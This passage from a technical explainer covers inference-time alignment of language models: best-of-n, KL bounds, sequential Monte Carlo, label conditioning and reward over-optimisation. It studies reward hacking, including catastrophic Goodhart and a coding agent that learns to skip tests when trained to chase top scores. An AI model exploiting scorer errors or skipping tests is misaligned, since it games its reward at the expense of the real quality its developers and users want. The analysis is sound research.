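Best-of-4 has a slightly lower mean reward than the tilt and a slightly higher KL divergence. It gives both the worst and the best response less probability than the tilt does. Best-of-*n* can never multiply a response's probability by more than *n*, because it can only return a response it has drawn. It also uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, best-of-4 would still return D 18.5% of the time, whereas the tilt would return D almost every time.

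The table also shows the trade-off between rejection sampling and best-of-n. With five draws, rejection sampling gives the higher mean reward, 2.25 against 1.87. At about the same KL divergence, best-of-14 does better but needs almost three times as many draws. Beirami and colleagues also conclude, in general, that best-of-n preserves more of the base model for a given gain in reward, while rejection sampling raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

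### The KL bound

Researchers long used a simple formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. To derive it, replace each response by its percentile *u* among the base model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniformly distributed percentile, and the best of *n* draws has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The KL divergence between the two is

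$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula assumes that every response is so improbable that the software hardly ever draws it twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is otherwise only an upper bound. In the example with *n* = 4, it gives 0.64 nats, while the true divergence is 0.57. If a model gives two answers equally often, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. Questions with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", come close to this case, and for them the formula was already loose at around 20 draws. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n is from the base model.

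The reverse divergence, from the base distribution to best-of-*n*, has a much larger bound, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives as *n* − 1 − log *n*. For *n* = 100, this is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 for the usual bound. The reverse bound is larger because poor responses quickly become rare under best-of-*n* as *n* grows. A response with the base model's median score is the best of 100 only if the other 99 draws score no higher.

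Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-*n* response beats a single response from the base model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, according to the same reward. Without ties, each of the *n* + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, and *n* of them are best-of-*n* candidates. The bound is 80% for *n* = 4 and 99% for *n* = 99. Ties lower the win rate, to 78% for best-of-4 in the example.

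### How close best-of-n comes to the optimal trade-off

In the example, the highest possible mean reward at best-of-4's KL divergence is about 1.80, so best-of-4 achieves 92% of the possible gain over the base model. Beirami and colleagues also found trade-offs between reward and KL divergence very close to the optimum in a three-response example, even though the best-of-n and tilted distributions could be very different. A method can therefore be nearly optimal in reward and KL divergence without sampling from the tilted distribution.

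Theory supports the result best for large *n*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy as *n* grows, but it assumes that each token is independent of the earlier ones. For small *n*, whether the result holds depends on the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-n stays far from the optimal trade-off until *n* reaches about 50.

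Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the optimum for real models. They prove that exact tilting raises the mean reward by β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example, where β is 1, the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.48, so the gain is 1.01. The covariance formula derived earlier gives the same gain, so the researchers could estimate the gain without training, by drawing base responses and weighting each by exp(*r*/β).

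Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and from a 7-billion-parameter chat model given prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On both tasks, best-of-n stayed on or near the estimated limit for every *n* they tried, up to 10,000. They acknowledge that the estimate is least reliable for strong steering. Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce a reward above that of the best sample or a KL divergence above ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, so the true limit for strong steering may be higher than the estimate.

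### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always picks the response with the highest score. Soft best-of-n instead picks one of the *n* responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as *n* grows, its output distribution approaches the exponentially tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between these two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and that no faster rate holds in general.

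With four draws and β at 1, soft best-of-n in the example gives A to D probabilities of 0.251, 0.323, 0.287 and 0.139, with a mean reward of 1.31. This is well below the target's 1.76, mainly because four draws include D less than a fifth of the time. But the KL divergence is also lower, at 0.18, and the mean reward is very close to the highest possible at that divergence, so soft best-of-n with few draws behaves like a weaker tilt.

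*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes another correction, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and returns the best. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the best response's percentile *u* has a density proportional to exp(μ*u*), apart from the small chance of drawing no responses. This tilts the percentile exponentially, so the method closely approximates tilting by reward when rewards are uniformly distributed.

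The software can also select before the response is complete. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) applies soft best-of-n to one reasoning step at a time. Mudgal and colleagues chose among blocks of up to 32 tokens, and they note that users then wait for only one block before they see text. With *K* candidates per block, their upper bound on the KL divergence is the number of blocks times (log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*). For six candidates and eight blocks, the bound is 7.7 nats, compared with 2.9 for the best of 50 complete responses. The true divergences may be lower, but repeatedly choosing the best block can steer the model strongly.

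### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also selects among partial responses, but it keeps track of how each selection changes the probabilities. It maintains a set of partial responses, called particles. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the three operations that it repeats:

1. Extend each particle by a token.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by a factor that reflects how promising the new text is.
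3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, resample by drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, and make the weights equal again.

Resampling copies promising openings (particles) and drops weak ones, so the sampler generates more of the later tokens from promising openings. Samplers usually resample when the effective sample size falls too low. This is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as one particle's weight dominates.

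In the earlier example, the base model begins a reply with "Sure" or "Well" equally often, and the prefix values are 0.2 and 0.6. If four of eight particles begin with each word, weighting them by prefix value gives an effective sample size of 6.4. Resampling then produces, on average, two particles that begin with "Sure" and six that begin with "Well", which matches the exact posterior.

When the replies are complete, the software divides each reply's true score by the prefix score it has already used. A good reply then has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 if it began with "Sure" and 1/0.6 = 1.67 if it began with "Well". On average, 0.4 good replies begin with "Sure" and 3.6 with "Well", so their total weights are 2 and 6, still a ratio of one to three.

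This last division corrects mistakes in the prefix scores. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives both openings 0.5. Resampling then leaves four of each on average, which lead to 0.8 good replies after "Sure" and 2.4 after "Well", all with the same weight. The ratio is still one to three, although only 3.2 of the eight replies are usable instead of 4. In token-by-token decoding, the same mistake would have changed the distribution. But SMC matches the target exactly only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and a prefix score of zero removes an opening that might have led to a good reply.

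SMC can run without prefix scores. Every particle then keeps the same weight until the end, and picking one in proportion to its final weight is soft best-of-n. Twisted SMC adds prefix scores, called twist functions. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the best twist is the exact prefix value. Finding that value generally takes too much computation, so developers design a twist by hand or train one. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced contrastive twist learning, a method for training twists.

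Resampling also makes the final responses less varied, since many of them continue from the same few openings. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found that SMC had to reduce the variety of four-token sequences in the output to raise the reward. A run with many particles reliably produces only one high-quality response, or a few at best.

Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, ran SMC repeatedly to try to improve its samples. They used diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over many steps. At each step, the method completes a partial text several times and averages exp(*r*/β) over the completions to estimate the prefix value, which it uses to set the weights. After each run, it picks one finished response at random according to the final weights. The next run includes this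 reference response among its particles at every step, then picks a new one. Dang and colleagues prove that this procedure, called particle Gibbs sampling, converges to the tilted distribution.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, particle Gibbs was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than SMC at the same computing budgets. A version that stopped as soon as a response's reward passed a threshold beat SMC by 1.1 to 2.8 points. It reached 90.07% accuracy with the equivalent of 2.9 particles per problem on average, and 94.47% with 24.8, so raising accuracy by 4.4 points took more than eight times the computation. Stopping at a threshold resembles rejection sampling, and it moves the output away from the tilted distribution. The higher accuracy shows that the method finds correct answers with less computation, not that it samples the tilted distribution more faithfully.

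### Importance sampling before the output layer

All of these samplers rely on the base model to write a good response by chance. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) introduces AISP, a method that searches for one instead. A language model represents the text so far as a vector just before it computes its token probabilities. AISP adds random noise to that vector at every position and then takes the most probable token, so the noise determines the whole response.

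AISP draws 32 sets of noise and scores the resulting responses. It averages the sets, giving more weight to those whose responses scored higher and correcting for the distribution it drew them from. The average becomes the centre of the next round of noise. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring of the 1,024 responses it generated.

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024, using three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two reward models and two preference datasets. AISP had a higher average reward than standard best-of-n in all 12 combinations. The largest percentage gain was with Llama-3-8B, from −2.38 to −1.39. They describe this as an improvement of about 40%, but adding a constant to every reward would change that percentage without changing which responses score higher. AISP's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses. For that combination,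 GPT-4 preferred AISP 51.3% of the time and best-of-n 42.0%. With the same models on the other dataset, it preferred each method 41.0% of the time.

The extra calculation in each round adds only about 1% more time, but AISP has to run its rounds one after another, while best-of-n can draw all its responses at once. AISP's KL penalty uses a reference distribution over noise rather than over the base model's ordinary responses, and its final step picks the response with the highest reward. The experiment shows that guided search finds high-reward text with fewer samples, but it doesn't test how closely the output follows the tilted base distribution.

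### Surrogate reward mixing

The methods so far require software that can score every candidate, which is impossible if the reward is a human judgement or a laboratory measurement. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) call such a reward the oracle in *Steered Not Stirred* and replace it with a mixture of scores that are easier to obtain, called surrogates. Their method, MARTINI, collects a small set of oracle scores or rankings, fits a function that predicts the oracle from the surrogates, and gives that function to an existing steering method.

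For weak steering, they prove that the KL divergence from the intended tilt to the one the mixture produces is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^* - g)}{2\beta^2},$$

where *r*\* is the oracle reward, *g* is the mixture's prediction, and the variance is over the base distribution. A prediction error with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives about 0.03 nats with β at 2 and 0.125 with β at 1. A constant error has no effect, because tilting cancels it. Better fitting can reduce the variance only so far, since some of what the oracle measures may be absent from every surrogate.

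In their language experiment, Sargood and colleagues steered a model that generates 128 tokens in eight steps. The oracle gave higher scores to text that was more predictable under Qwen2.5-1.5B. The surrogates were scores from two smaller language models, a classifier of grammatical acceptability, and a measure of word variety. After fitting on either 256 numerical scores or 256 rankings of eight texts each, the mixture's tilt was closer to the oracle's than the tilt of any alternative they reported. At one moderate steering strength, the mixture's text was also closer to the target than text from the other surrogate-based methods. By one measure, strong enough steering left the text further from the target than no steering. The experiment used no human judges, and predictable text isn't necessarily good.

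Mixing rewards can define a better target distribution, which a better sampler can then approximate more closely. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) considers both tasks together, with a learner that estimates the rewards from noisy feedback while it samples. The paper finds that learning to sample from a tilted distribution is a statistically different problem from learning to find the best response. Sampling requires the relative rewards of all the plausible responses, while an optimiser can ignore a response once it is clearly not the best.

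### Measuring how far a trained model falls short

Because these samplers leave the base model unchanged, they provide a reference for judging training. For a model *q* trained by KL-regularised RL, the earlier proof of the optimum gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta) = \log Z - \left(\frac{\text{mean reward of } q}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right).$$

We can estimate the terms in brackets from the trained model's samples, and *Z*, the average of exp(*r*/β), from the base model's samples. For best-of-4 in the example, with β at 1, the formula gives 1.23 − (1.71 − 0.57), or about 0.08 nats. When good responses are rare, a simple average estimates *Z* poorly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* uses SMC to bound log *Z* from above and below, and so measures a model's distance from the target in both directions.

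Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared trained models with the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence rather than with a single target. They trained with PPO and GRPO under many settings and reported each algorithm's best run. At every KL divergence they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of best-of-n's reward gain. The researchers see this as a structural limitation of current RL methods. Their evidence for that is limited to two small models and two tasks, but the base model can't be the cause of the shortfall, since best-of-n found the higher-reward responses by sampling from it. The trained models answer with a single draw, while best-of-n may need thousands, so the comparison shows how much of the available reward training missed rather than which method needs less compute to run.

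A developer could test a label-conditioned model in a similar way. Rejection sampling supplies responses from the exact posterior, and the average over them of

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, \text{good})}$$

is the KL divergence from that posterior to the model's output. It is also the excess loss Δ in Russo's bound on the success rate, so a measured value would say how far the model's success rate could be from the posterior's. The test suits models fine-tuned on labelled samples from a known base model. It is harder to apply to labels added during pretraining, where the prior is the distribution of the training text and there is no separate base model to draw from.

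## Why a high-reward label may not produce better text

A model can exactly reproduce the posterior, the distribution of responses given a label, and still write poor text, because that distribution may favour the wrong responses. This can happen when the label picks out one level of quality, when responses received it partly by luck, or when the scorer made a mistake. The model may also never learn the posterior for a label if too few training examples carried it.

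### Requests that penalise better responses

In the four-response example, a request for a reward of exactly 2 ruled out D, which has a reward of 3. Normally distributed errors in the labels soften this effect but don't remove it, as Zhou and Levine showed. For a requested score *c*, an error variance of σ² and a guidance weight of *w*, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,\big(c - r(x,y)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

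If σ² is 1 and the user asks for a reward of 2, ordinary conditioning gives D a probability of 0.071. Raising the weight to 4 lowers this to 0.034, below D's base probability of 0.05. The mean reward still rises, from 1.33 to 1.83, because A falls almost to zero and C gets most of the probability.

Requesting a higher score *c* favours high rewards more strongly, because expanding the square leaves a factor of exp(*cr*/σ²). Requesting a score of exactly 10 would give D a probability of 99.8%. But D would receive a recorded score of 10 or more only about once in a trillion times, so no training set would contain that label and the network would have to extrapolate from the labels it was trained on.

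Contrastive guidance, Zhou and Levine's method of comparing predictions under two requested scores, needs only labels that occur in the data. With a higher score *c*₊, a lower score *c*₋ and a weight of *w*, it gives exponential tilting with

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{w\,(c_+ - c_-)}{\sigma^2}.$$

A user could get a β of ½ in the example by comparing 3 with 2 at a weight of 2, or 3 with 1 at a weight of 1.

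Frans and colleagues avoid the problem with a two-valued label that marks whether an action is at least as good as average. In the example, B, C and D all beat the average of 0.75, so conditioning on the label doubles the probability of each and raises the mean reward to 1.5. Conditioning on this label never favours a worse response over a better one, but it treats B and D alike. The method of Frans and colleagues, CFGRL, can also steer an agent towards a goal without estimating rewards. They report that guidance sometimes doubled the success rate of ordinary goal-conditioned imitation, and that stronger guidance helped up to a point, after which performance broke down.

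### Networks that ignore the requested value

All these formulas assume that the network has learned what the labels mean. Zhou and Levine tested this assumption on 20 simulated robot-manipulation tasks. They labeled each action with its advantage, which is how much more reward it should bring than the average action in the same situation. For a single response to a prompt, the advantage is the reward minus the base model's mean reward.

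Zhou and Levine found that an ordinary advantage-conditioned network often produced equally good actions whatever advantage they requested, and its actions often fell short when they requested a high one. Replacing the true labels with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates, so the network was learning little from the labels. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as drawing new random noise did. A transformer, which can represent more complicated behaviour, had the same problem.

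Zhou and Levine attribute this partly to the data, which usually contain only one action for each situation. The network sees few direct comparisons between good and bad actions, and it can reduce most of its loss by predicting a typical one. To address this, they trained one network to imitate actions without labels and a second to learn only the correction that a label should make. They also sampled extra "imagined" actions in each situation and labelled them with estimated advantages. Both changes made the network more responsive to the label and improved its performance, but using more than seven imagined actions per situation brought no further gain.

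The full method, Advantage Guidance, outperformed eight other methods on 26 tasks, with ten runs of each. All the methods used the same value estimates, so the differences came from how they turned those estimates into actions. CFGRL usually did worse, which Zhou and Levine attribute to the information lost by using a two-valued label. With enough samples, choosing the best of several sampled actions did slightly better than Advantage Guidance on the 20 original tasks, but it required more computation and did worse on the other six at every sample size.

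Contrastive guidance explains only part of the success. On the 20 original tasks, simply requesting a high value worked about as well once the network had learned to respond to its label. Contrastive guidance was clearly better only on the six other tasks, where the data came from near-expert demonstrations and a high request could easily fall outside the training range. Level matching therefore seems to have been a smaller problem than networks not responding to their labels.

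A coarse label can also support steady progress over repeated rounds of training. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned from two-valued advantage labels over three rounds. Its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round also added new human corrections, so the labels account for only part of the improvement.

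The algebra also applies to text, but the experimental results may not. Level matching affects requests for numerical ratings, such as 3 on a scale of 0 to 4. It doesn't affect a "good" label or a top quantile, because no response ranks above those labels. Cui and colleagues' mathematics results showed that language models can also respond to quality labels more readily than these control networks did. Writing and labelling several responses to each prompt, as Luo and colleagues did with critiques, provides the same kind of comparison as imagined actions.

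Applying contrastive guidance one token at a time introduces another error. Suppose again that A and D share a first word, and that B and C share a different first word. Comparing the predictions for scores of 3 and 2 at every token gives D a probability of 42%, while the exact tilt gives it 29%. Zhou and Levine's method generates a whole action at once, so their experiments don't test this case.

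### Luck in the reward

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always earns 1, or a gamble that earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The training data contain both actions equally often. Only the gamble ever earns 3, so a model conditioned on a reward of 3 will always gamble. It correctly infers which action preceded that reward, but it will earn only 0.3 on average, compared with 1 from the safe action.

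A threshold label helps only if the cut-off is low enough. If "good" means a reward of at least 1, the model takes the safe action 91% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.94, but if "good" means at least 2, the model always gambles.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a request for a given total reward, or return, will succeed. They assume that at least a fraction α of the data earned the requested return from the same starting point. They also assume that each action has a predictable result except with probability ε, and that the agent subtracts each reward it receives from the amount it still requests. If a task has *H* steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then

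$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

When nothing is left to chance, ε is zero and a perfectly trained model earns at least the return the user requests. But even a small amount of chance can make this guarantee useless. With ten steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step, and a tenth of the data at the requested return, the bound on the shortfall is 12, which is more than the largest possible return of 10.

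Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which changing the request cannot fix the problem. One action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data. The other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90% of the data. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for success picks each one half the time. They count this as a failure because always choosing the first action would succeed 90% of the time, but it is still a large improvement on the data, raising the success rate from 18% to 50%. Conditioning on a plain success label is cautious, as Russo's analysis also showed, whereas asking for a rare high return can make the agent perform worse than the data.

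### Where luck enters text

This problem largely does not arise when the model writes a single response and the scorer always gives the same text the same score. Nothing random happens after the model chooses a token, so a response that earned a high score would earn it again. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the reward as depending only on the finished text.

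A text can also get a high label because of who happened to rate it. Suppose everybody gives a clear answer 4 stars, while a joke gets 5 stars from one reader in ten and 1 star from everyone else. If each label comes from one reader, a request for 5 stars always produces the joke, even though it averages only 1.4 stars. Averaging several ratings for each label would mostly solve this. A reward model that predicts the average rating has the same effect without requiring more ratings for each text, but it adds its own prediction errors.

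Even with a perfect scorer, the outcome of a conversation or a task that uses tools depends partly on chance, because the model doesn't control what a user or a tool does next. A programming agent that skips its tests finishes sooner, and if its code happens to work, it may earn the highest score in the dataset. An agent trained on that dataset would then learn to skip tests when asked for the highest score.

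The remedy is to label each choice with its expected reward instead of the reward that happened to follow. In the gambling example, the average reward is 0.65, so the safe action has an advantage of +0.35 and the gamble has −0.35. Conditioning on a positive advantage therefore selects the safe action. CFGRL and Advantage Guidance work this way when they use value estimates, so luck affects them less than it affects methods that condition on the recorded return. But the developer has to estimate the expected reward, and any error in that estimate carries over to the labels.

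A model that conditions on the return of a complete episode also can't reliably combine the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* with R²CSL, a method that learns the highest return in the data from each situation and requests that return at every step. They prove that this does at least as well as starting with any target return and only subtracting the rewards received so far.

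However, R²CSL doesn't separate skill from luck. In the gambling example, the highest recorded return is 3, so the method would condition on 3 and gamble, even though conditioning on 1 earns more. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate a high percentile of the returns instead of the maximum. In the gambling example, the 99th percentile is also 3, but the 90th is 1, which would lead to the safe action. In their tests on simulated walking robots, higher percentiles generally worked better, with total scores of 559, 602 and 623 at the 90th, 99th and 99.9th. Chance has little effect on how those robots move, so their high returns usually reflect good actions.

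Episodes are harder to combine in text. Everything already written stays in the prompt, so two different openings never lead to the same situation, and only the network's ability to generalise can connect them. Labelling smaller units, as Korbak and colleagues did with sentences, provides some of the same benefit as combining episodes.

### Labels with too few examples

A rare label is hard to learn because training averages the loss over all labels. If a label appears on 1% of the samples, an error confined to that label adds only a hundredth of its size to the average loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise by comparing a trained model with one that has learned the posterior exactly. If *L* is the excess loss averaged over all situations and returns in the data, the shortfall in return is at most

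$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

where *C* measures how much more often the steered model enters any situation than the data do. Here, α is the smallest share of the data with the requested return in any situation. Reducing that share tenfold makes the possible shortfall ten times larger.

For long tasks, that share can be tiny even when luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the better route requires many good actions, each of which appears only 10% of the time in the data. For a request to favour this route, the data must include roughly 10<sup>*H*/2</sup> attempts at a task of *H* steps, or ten billion attempts for 20 steps. Conventional reinforcement learning needs far less data because it learns the value of each step separately. Similarly, if a model gets each of ten independent steps in a proof right half the time, only one proof in 1,024 will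 be entirely correct. Half of the individual steps will still be correct, so high-reward labels are much less scarce for steps than for whole proofs.

In one experiment on the effect of rare returns, a point had to move to a goal in the centre of a square. The data came from random walks that drifted towards one corner. Return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose steadily as the point approached the goal, but did poorly when only the goal earned a reward. When a surrounding ring also carried a penalty, they failed to earn a positive return, because almost every walk that reached the goal had spent more time in the ring than at the goal. The possible movements and the random walks were the same in all three versions, so the reward alone determined whether the data contained useful labels.

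On standard control benchmarks, conventional methods beat return conditioning on most of the datasets tested. The exception was a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. With only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but covered few situations, a return-conditioned transformer did better than the conventional methods. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the conventional methods recovered. Each result combines only three runs, so small differences mean little.

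Even within the range of its training data, a network may not interpolate. Emmons and colleagues trained a walking robot on a mixture of medium-quality and expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced 105. The network had learned two kinds of behaviour, and the request only switched between them. Emmons and colleagues tuned the requested return for every task by trying out different values, and they describe choosing it from the data alone as an open problem.

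Liu and colleagues showed how much the choice of requested return matters. They trained the same kind of network as Emmons and colleagues and requested fixed returns, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour.

| Robot and training data | Request 0.7 | Request 0.9 | Request 1.1 | R²CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium-quality | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Cheetah, mixed early training | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 |
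| Walker, medium and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| Total over nine datasets | 490.6 | 523.7 | 502.7 | 601.9 |

Asking for more than expert performance almost halved the cheetah's score with medium-quality data, but it greatly raised the walker's score, where the data included expert behaviour. Choosing the best of the three requests for each dataset would have given a total of 587. Most of R²CSL's gain over fixed requests may therefore come from asking for an achievable return rather than from combining parts of different episodes. In two larger mazes, which do require such combinations, R²CSL and the fixed requests all scored below 1 out of 100.

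No comparable experiment seems to have isolated the effect of coverage in text, but the same causes apply. A control token that never appeared in training has a vector with no learned meaning, though a number or written description may generalise from similar labels. Labels can also conflict with the text so far. If a model has just written an insult after the token "good", few or no training examples show how a well-rated reply continues from there. A textual version of R²CSL would change the label to the best rating still achievable.

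A developer can avoid the worst cases by defining labels relative to the data. For example, a "top fifth" label always covers a fifth of the examples, whatever their absolute quality. Quark uses relative labels like this and gradually raises the standard over repeated rounds. Contrastive guidance also keeps its labels within the training range, but using a large guidance weight is another form of extrapolation. Zhou and Levine found that setting the weight too high usually reduced performance.

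### Selecting for the scorer's mistakes

A model can learn a common label perfectly and still write bad text if the scorer is wrong. The measured score *U* is the true quality *V* plus an error *X*, so selecting responses with a high *U* favours both high *V* and high *X*. If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, half of any high score is error on average. A cut-off of 4 then selects responses with a mean score of 4.4 and a mean quality of 2.2. Mean quality is lower than the mean score, but a stricter cut-off still improves it.

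Larger errors can reverse that improvement. Suppose the scorer is exact except for one response in a thousand, where a glitch adds 10 to the score regardless of quality. The mean quality is 2.27 with a cut-off of 2, but it falls to 1.89 with a cut-off of 3 and 0.13 with a cut-off of 4. Responses whose quality exceeds 4 are much rarer than glitches, so nearly every response that passes the highest cut-off is one of average quality whose score was raised by a glitch.

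Kwa and colleagues describe this in terms of the tails of the error distribution. They assume that errors are independent of quality and let the cut-off rise without limit. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to its value before any selection. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

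A KL penalty doesn't prevent this outcome. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the mean score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase at only 0.0003 nats. The more extreme the scores, the less KL divergence the same increase requires, so a model can get a very high average reward while its output barely changes. Exponential tilting isn't defined here, because the average of exp(*r*/β) is infinite for every β.

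Kwa and colleagues note that these low-divergence solutions are only one family among many, and that training may not find them. They worry more about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the average score is high, a model can raise it further by making rare errors more extreme, and can free up KL divergence for this by giving up some of its ordinary quality.

The measurements in "Catastrophic Goodhart" suggest that the reward models it tested didn't make extreme errors often enough for a language model to gain much reward by exploiting them. When Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked approximately normally distributed. The results for random sequences of tokens were less clear. The paper also used gradients to search for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that wrote the best sequence found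 1% of the time would increase its mean reward by only 0.026, while its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35 nats. These results make catastrophic errors seem less likely, but a better search might find higher scores, and the tests covered only two reward models, both from before mid-2024.

### Over-optimisation with ordinary errors

Quality can decline even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed. In a 2023 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that continued optimisation against small reward models eventually reduced true quality. The theory of Kwa and colleagues predicts no such decline if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurred because the errors depend on quality. For example, the features that fool a reward model may also make a response worse.

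An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how dependence between quality and scoring error can cause the decline. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad responses. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. Responses that score above 1 have a mean quality of about 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the mean to about 0.32, because overrated ordinary responses then outnumber good ones. As the cut-off rises further, the mean approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the overrated responses need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since quality stops improving at that limit.

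Conditioning on a "good" label can limit the damage, because it multiplies a response's probability by at most 1/*p*(good | *x*). If "good" means the top fifth of responses, a glitch that appears in 0.1% of them can rise to at most 0.5%. This limit weakens if the developer repeats the process, discarding the old samples and sorting new ones each time. After three rounds, the glitch could appear in 12.5% of responses.

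A developer can also transform the scores, for example by replacing each one with its percentile. This removes the extra influence of a very large error, but the overrated response still ranks too high. Kwa and colleagues warn against transforming scores when extreme values are real. For example, profits and losses from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss.

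### Choosing how strongly to select

Best-of-n has the same weakness. With the scorer that glitches once in a thousand responses, the highest-scoring of 10 draws has a mean quality of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.3. With 1,000 draws, the mean falls to about 1.4, because a batch that large usually contains a glitch. The best number of draws is somewhere between 10 and 1,000, but it can't be identified from the scores, which keep rising as draws are added.

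Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. They prove that as selection becomes stronger, true reward must either rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present this as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, although in the first case true reward never falls.

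Their theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are ranked by score, and true quality is 1 for the top 0.1%, 0 for the rest of the top 10%, 1 from there down to the median, and 0 below the median. The mean quality of the highest-scoring response is then 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.07 with 30 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases, which plausibly describes many imperfect scorers.

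Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means selecting less aggressively than the scores would suggest. A developer can hedge by drawing fewer responses or using soft best-of-n. They also introduced Best-of-Poisson, a hedging method with only one setting to adjust. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

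Whether softer selection helps depends on the size of the errors. In the glitch example, with raw scores and β at 1, adding 10 to a response's score multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Soft best-of-100 would therefore choose a glitch about 99% of the time when the batch contained one. The analysis by Khalaf and colleagues assumes evenly spread scores, which a developer can obtain by converting raw scores to percentiles. With percentiles and β at 0.2, the tilt can multiply the probability of any response by at most about five.

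Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the right setting by taking a set of responses that have both the scorer's rating and a true rating, and looking for the point where the average true rating peaks. They report that hedged selection gave a better trade-off between true reward and distance from the base model than ordinary best-of-n, with little extra computation. The true ratings are the most expensive part if people have to provide them, and a developer would need new ones whenever a change of model, prompts or scorer altered how high scores relate to quality.

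## How the control methods compare on common tests

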